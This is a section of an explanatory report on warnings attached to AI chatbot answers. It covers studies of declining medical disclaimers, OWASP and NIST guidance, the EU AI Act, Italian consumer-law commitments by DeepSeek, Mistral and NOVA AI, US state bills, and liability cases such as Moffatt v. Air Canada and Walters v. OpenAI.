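This was a form of source checking, but orange could mean either that a claim was contradicted or that the search couldn't find it. Unmarked text could also include factual claims that nobody had been able to check. A green mark came with a link, but Gemini hadn't necessarily used the linked page to write its answer. The tool skipped code and tables, and it ran only if the user pressed the button.

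Google appears to have withdrawn the "double-check responses" feature. Its help index still listed the feature in November 2025, but by October 2026 the help page had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and described only a Sources button, which opens a panel of links. Google doesn't provide links for every response, and some links lead to related content rather than evidence for a statement. A Gemini user can still open a page and compare it with the answer, but the help page no longer describes any marks that show where to start.

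### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots can also include a disclaimer in the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested how often models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek did so. They used 500 medical questions based on common internet searches and 1,500 images, divided equally between mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. Between February and April 2025 they submitted each item to each model three times. (DeepSeek's models received only the questions.)

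Only an explicit statement of the model's limits counted, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". A suggestion to see a doctor did not. On the medical questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. The 2025 models had these rates:

| Model | Medical questions | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
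|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

The 2025 result for medical questions is clear, but the decline since 2022 is less certain. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the statistical test of the decline uses only four yearly averages.

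For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for Gemini, and a simple average of the four models in the table is about 10%. The evidence of a decline is better for OpenAI's models. Successive versions of GPT-4o included a disclaimer with 11.7% of answers about mammograms in May 2024, 1.7% in August and none in November.

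The disclaimers were also badly matched to the risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer could lead someone to take a dangerous combination. But the models included disclaimers more often for images that showed signs of serious disease. More accurate models included fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64 across all image types. Newer models were probably also more accurate, so this doesn't show that developers removed disclaimers because the answers had improved.

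Sharma and colleagues sent their questions through the programming interface for software developers, so they did not test the notices that a chatbot's website displays around an answer. A person using ChatGPT in 2025 could get a medical answer with no disclaimer in it and still see the general warning on the page.

#### Later evidence

A second study seems to contradict the first. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised consulting a medical professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse. The advice was stronger for more urgent cases.

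The results conflict mostly because the researchers counted different things. Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on one scale, from "no disclaimer" at the bottom to urgent advice to seek care at the top. Grok 3 never included a disclaimer in Sharma and colleagues' tests, but 89% of its answers in the Reis study contained an explicit or urgent referral. The questions in the Reis study also came from people with undiagnosed symptoms, for whom seeing a doctor is natural advice. GPT-4o rated the answers, including its own, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from moderate to substantial.

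A referral can be more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the patient something to do. But it doesn't warn that the rest of the answer may be wrong. A patient who reads an incorrect drug dose followed by "see your doctor if the pain persists" might take that dose and wait to see whether the pain goes away.

The difference in definitions doesn't fully explain the different results. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, counted explicit statements that the model could not give formal medical advice or a diagnosis. It found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's responses, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. These were older models, but late-2024 versions of GPT-4o had rates close to zero on Sharma and colleagues' images. Prompt wording, image type and the exact model version could all affect the rate. The near-zero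 figures are therefore good evidence about the models and prompts that Sharma and colleagues tested, but weaker evidence about medical conversations since then.

#### Why companies might drop them

Sharma and colleagues could not determine why the disclaimers declined, because developers don't publish how they train this behaviour. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher not involved in the study, suggests a commercial motive in O'Donnell's article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, because without disclaimers people worry less about false advice and use the product more. Pataranutaporn also argues that leaving users to judge the answers frees companies from any obligation to give correct ones.

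An Anthropic spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the company trains Claude to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions, and that its usage policy classes diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses and requires a qualified professional to review any AI-assisted content or decision. A hospital can follow that rule, but a person asking about a symptom at home has no reviewer unless they take the answer to a doctor.

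Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer matters more than including one in every answer, since fixed warnings did little to change people's decisions in the experiments described earlier.

### Guidance for organisations

Two widely used guides advise organisations to combine review of AI output with disclosure to users. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, included "Overreliance" as a separate entry in its 2023 list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. In the 2025 list it became part of a broader entry called "Misinformation". OWASP recommends grounding answers in trusted sources, having people cross-check important output, validating output automatically, labelling AI-generated content, telling users about the system's limits and training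 them to check answers themselves.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative AI Profile* in July 2024. NIST calls hallucination "confabulation" and treats automation bias as a separate risk that arises when people work with AI systems. Its suggested actions include verifying the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during later monitoring, which takes more work than displaying a notice.

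Both documents are voluntary. Neither sets a maximum error rate or a number of outputs to check, so an organisation could follow them with either a careful audit or a quick look at a few drafts.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

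None of this obliges a company to warn readers about errors. Commenting on the Italian cases described below, the law firm BDK Advokati concluded in *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) that the Act itself would not have required DeepSeek to inform users about hallucinations. The exemption for reviewed text requires a review, but the review need not catch the errors, so a publisher could use the exemption for an article in which the reviewer had missed an invented quotation.

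Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The article generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they check every output. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. Neither article covers an ordinary chatbot answering general questions.

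The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 14 would start to apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations should confirm the date for their own system in the Act's current text.

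### Italy's cases over hallucination warnings

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, obtained hallucination warnings that the AI Act doesn't require. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users that its chatbot could produce false information. According to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, the authority treated this as a possible unfair commercial practice because, without a clear warning, people could not make an informed decision about using the chatbot, particularly for health, money or legal problems.

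DeepSeek argued that no AI developer can avoid hallucinations. According to the law-firm blog GALA, it maintained that it had met its duty of care by improving its training data and giving its models access to outside sources. But the authority's complaint was about what users knew, and a company can tell users about errors it can't prevent.

The case ended without a fine. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported on 5 January 2026 that the authority had accepted binding commitments from the company. In a statement of 30 April 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) described the outcomes of this case and two others, against the French company Mistral and the operator of NOVA AI, a Turkish service that gives access to several chatbots. The authority made no finding of infringement in any of the three cases.

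All three companies added permanent notices in Italian below their chat windows, with links to more information. They also agreed to warn people, before registration or payment, that the output may be unreliable and needs checking. Mistral's notice reads roughly "Le Chat may make mistakes. Please check responses", according to The Next Web. NOVA AI's operator must also explain that its service only passes on answers from other companies' chatbots. A company that did not comply within 120 days risked having its case reopened and being fined up to about $11.6 million.

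These are mainly disclosure duties. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, but the authority recognised that current technology can't prevent them entirely. The published summary gives no required error rate.

The commitments bind three companies under Italian consumer law, and no court has ruled on whether other companies must do the same. The Next Web therefore goes further than the cases do when it concludes that a disclaimer in the terms of service is no longer enough for AI companies in Europe. The commitments do show that the authority is likely to ask for a warning where people read the answers.

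### California and New York

California has a narrower rule for health care. Under AB 3030, in force since January 2025, clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must tell them that AI generated the message and how to reach a human. The AI notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments or bills don't need one.

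A clinic can leave out the notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law therefore requires either disclosure or review, and sets no standard of accuracy for either. This is reasonable if review works well, but doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed errors in some drafts. If a patient had received one of those drafts, the California rule would not have required a notice, because a doctor had read the message.

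The notice doesn't have to mention errors either, so it is an AI label rather than a reliability warning. The contact details may be its most useful part, because they give the patient a way to check.

A New York bill introduced in 2025 (S934) would require companies to warn users, in the interface of a generative AI system, that its output may be inaccurate. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already carry such notices. The bill would make them mandatory, but it would not require anyone to review the output or mark the doubtful parts.

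### Does a disclaimer limit liability?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held a company responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the case to the tribunal.

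Blanchard and colleagues note that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal treated it as part of Air Canada's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the site against another. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

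Air Canada was held liable because the chatbot's information was wrong and the airline had been careless. The airline's defence did not rely on a warning that the chatbot could make mistakes, so the ruling doesn't settle what effect a disclaimer would have had. As a small-claims decision, it also doesn't bind other courts. But the chatbot's answer linked directly to the correct policy, which was in some ways better than a warning, and the link still did not protect the airline.

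A disclaimer helped the developer in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. The court reasoned partly that ChatGPT's warnings about inaccurate output would keep a reasonable reader from taking the statement as fact. It also relied on the journalist's disbelief, the lack of evidence that OpenAI had been at fault, and Walters' failure to show any damage. The case might therefore have ended the same way without the warnings.

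The two decisions are compatible because they concern different legal questions. Defamation depends on how a reader would understand a statement about someone, so a warning can change what the statement means. Moffatt was a customer asking a company about its own prices, and had good reason to believe the answer. A business that puts a chatbot on its website to answer such questions will probably struggle to argue that customers should have ignored the answers.

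Blanchard and colleagues also point to courts that have sanctioned lawyers for fabricated citations. They infer that responsibility depends on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, not only on whether someone disclosed that it could be wrong. This inference fits Moffatt and the lawyers' cases better than it fits Walters.

Developers still rely on their terms of use. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes OpenAI's October 2025 change to its usage policies as part of an effort to protect the company from liability. Some lawyers celebrated the change as a ban on legal advice, but ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request. A second New York bill from 2025 (S5668) would limit this kind of protection by making companies liable for certain harms from a chatbot's misleading information. Telling users that they were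 talking to a machine would not be enough to avoid liability.
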